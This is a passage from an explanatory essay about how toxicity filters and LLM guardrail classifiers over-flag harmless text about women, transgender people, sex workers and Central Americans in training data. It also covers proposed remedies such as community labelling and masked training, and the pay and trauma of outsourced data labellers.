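The rates at which guardrails flagged sentences are easier to interpret, because nobody chose the sentences by whether a guardrail had flagged them. Among sentences that had set off a filter, guardrails were more likely to flag those about women and transgender people. But some of those sentences may come from pornographic sites, so the higher rate could be partly correct. To separate bias from accuracy, researchers would have to compare how often guardrails flag sentences about each group that people had judged harmless.

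Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They did not do this separately for each group. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. One of the sentences they would have kept explained how doctors examine warts, and Dolma's classifier had marked it as toxic. Another praised an African American drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters.

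Those figures overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also too few to represent the communities involved. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but so many of their answers were "keep" that they would have agreed on much of this by chance. They scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

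The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as goods, and marked 22 others to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services. A more accurate classifier can't settle whether a model should learn from such text, because the answer depends on what its developers want the model to represent.

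The researchers also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged. MD-Judge labelled 2,948 of these as toxic or demeaning. Some of its labels are surely wrong, but filters can evidently remove harmless writing about a community while leaving some of the abuse against it in the training data.

### Better classifiers and better labels

Defenders of filtering reply that these harms come from crude tools and that better ones would reduce them. The 2026 audit partly supports this. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. Replacing the list with either classifier would have kept over 90% of those sentences.

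But larger, newer models aren't necessarily better. Llama-Guard, a far larger and newer model, flagged 95.9% of the same sentences, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. Either the sentences really were objectionable, perhaps because they came from a few pornographic pages, or the guardrails share the word list's error. It's impossible to tell which from the published rates. The researchers analysed regions with as few as 50 sentences, so a handful of repetitive websites could produce rates this extreme.

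A second reply is that members of a community should help label text about it. They're more likely to know when a slur is meant as friendly, and Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which harm detectors performed worst on writing by the people they were meant to protect. The team recommends consulting affected groups and publishing how often each word list flags each group, but didn't test whether this works. Researchers could test the use of community labels by training two copies of a classifier on the same posts, one with labels from community members and one with labels from the general public, then comparing their errors on new posts.

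Developers can also avoid some of this harm without deleting any text. Wang and colleagues' masked training, for example, keeps toxic passages as context but doesn't teach the model to write them. A wrongly flagged post would still help the model understand a dialect, but would give it less practice writing in that dialect.

### The people who label the text

Most of these remedies rely on people to read and label hateful and sexual material. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label text for a toxicity detector. Some passages graphically described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and all four whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them.

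Interviews with four people can document what they went through but not how common such injuries are among labellers. The workers recalled having to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama disputed this and put the number at 70. Community labelling could make this burden more personal, because the people best able to judge hatred of a group are often its members.
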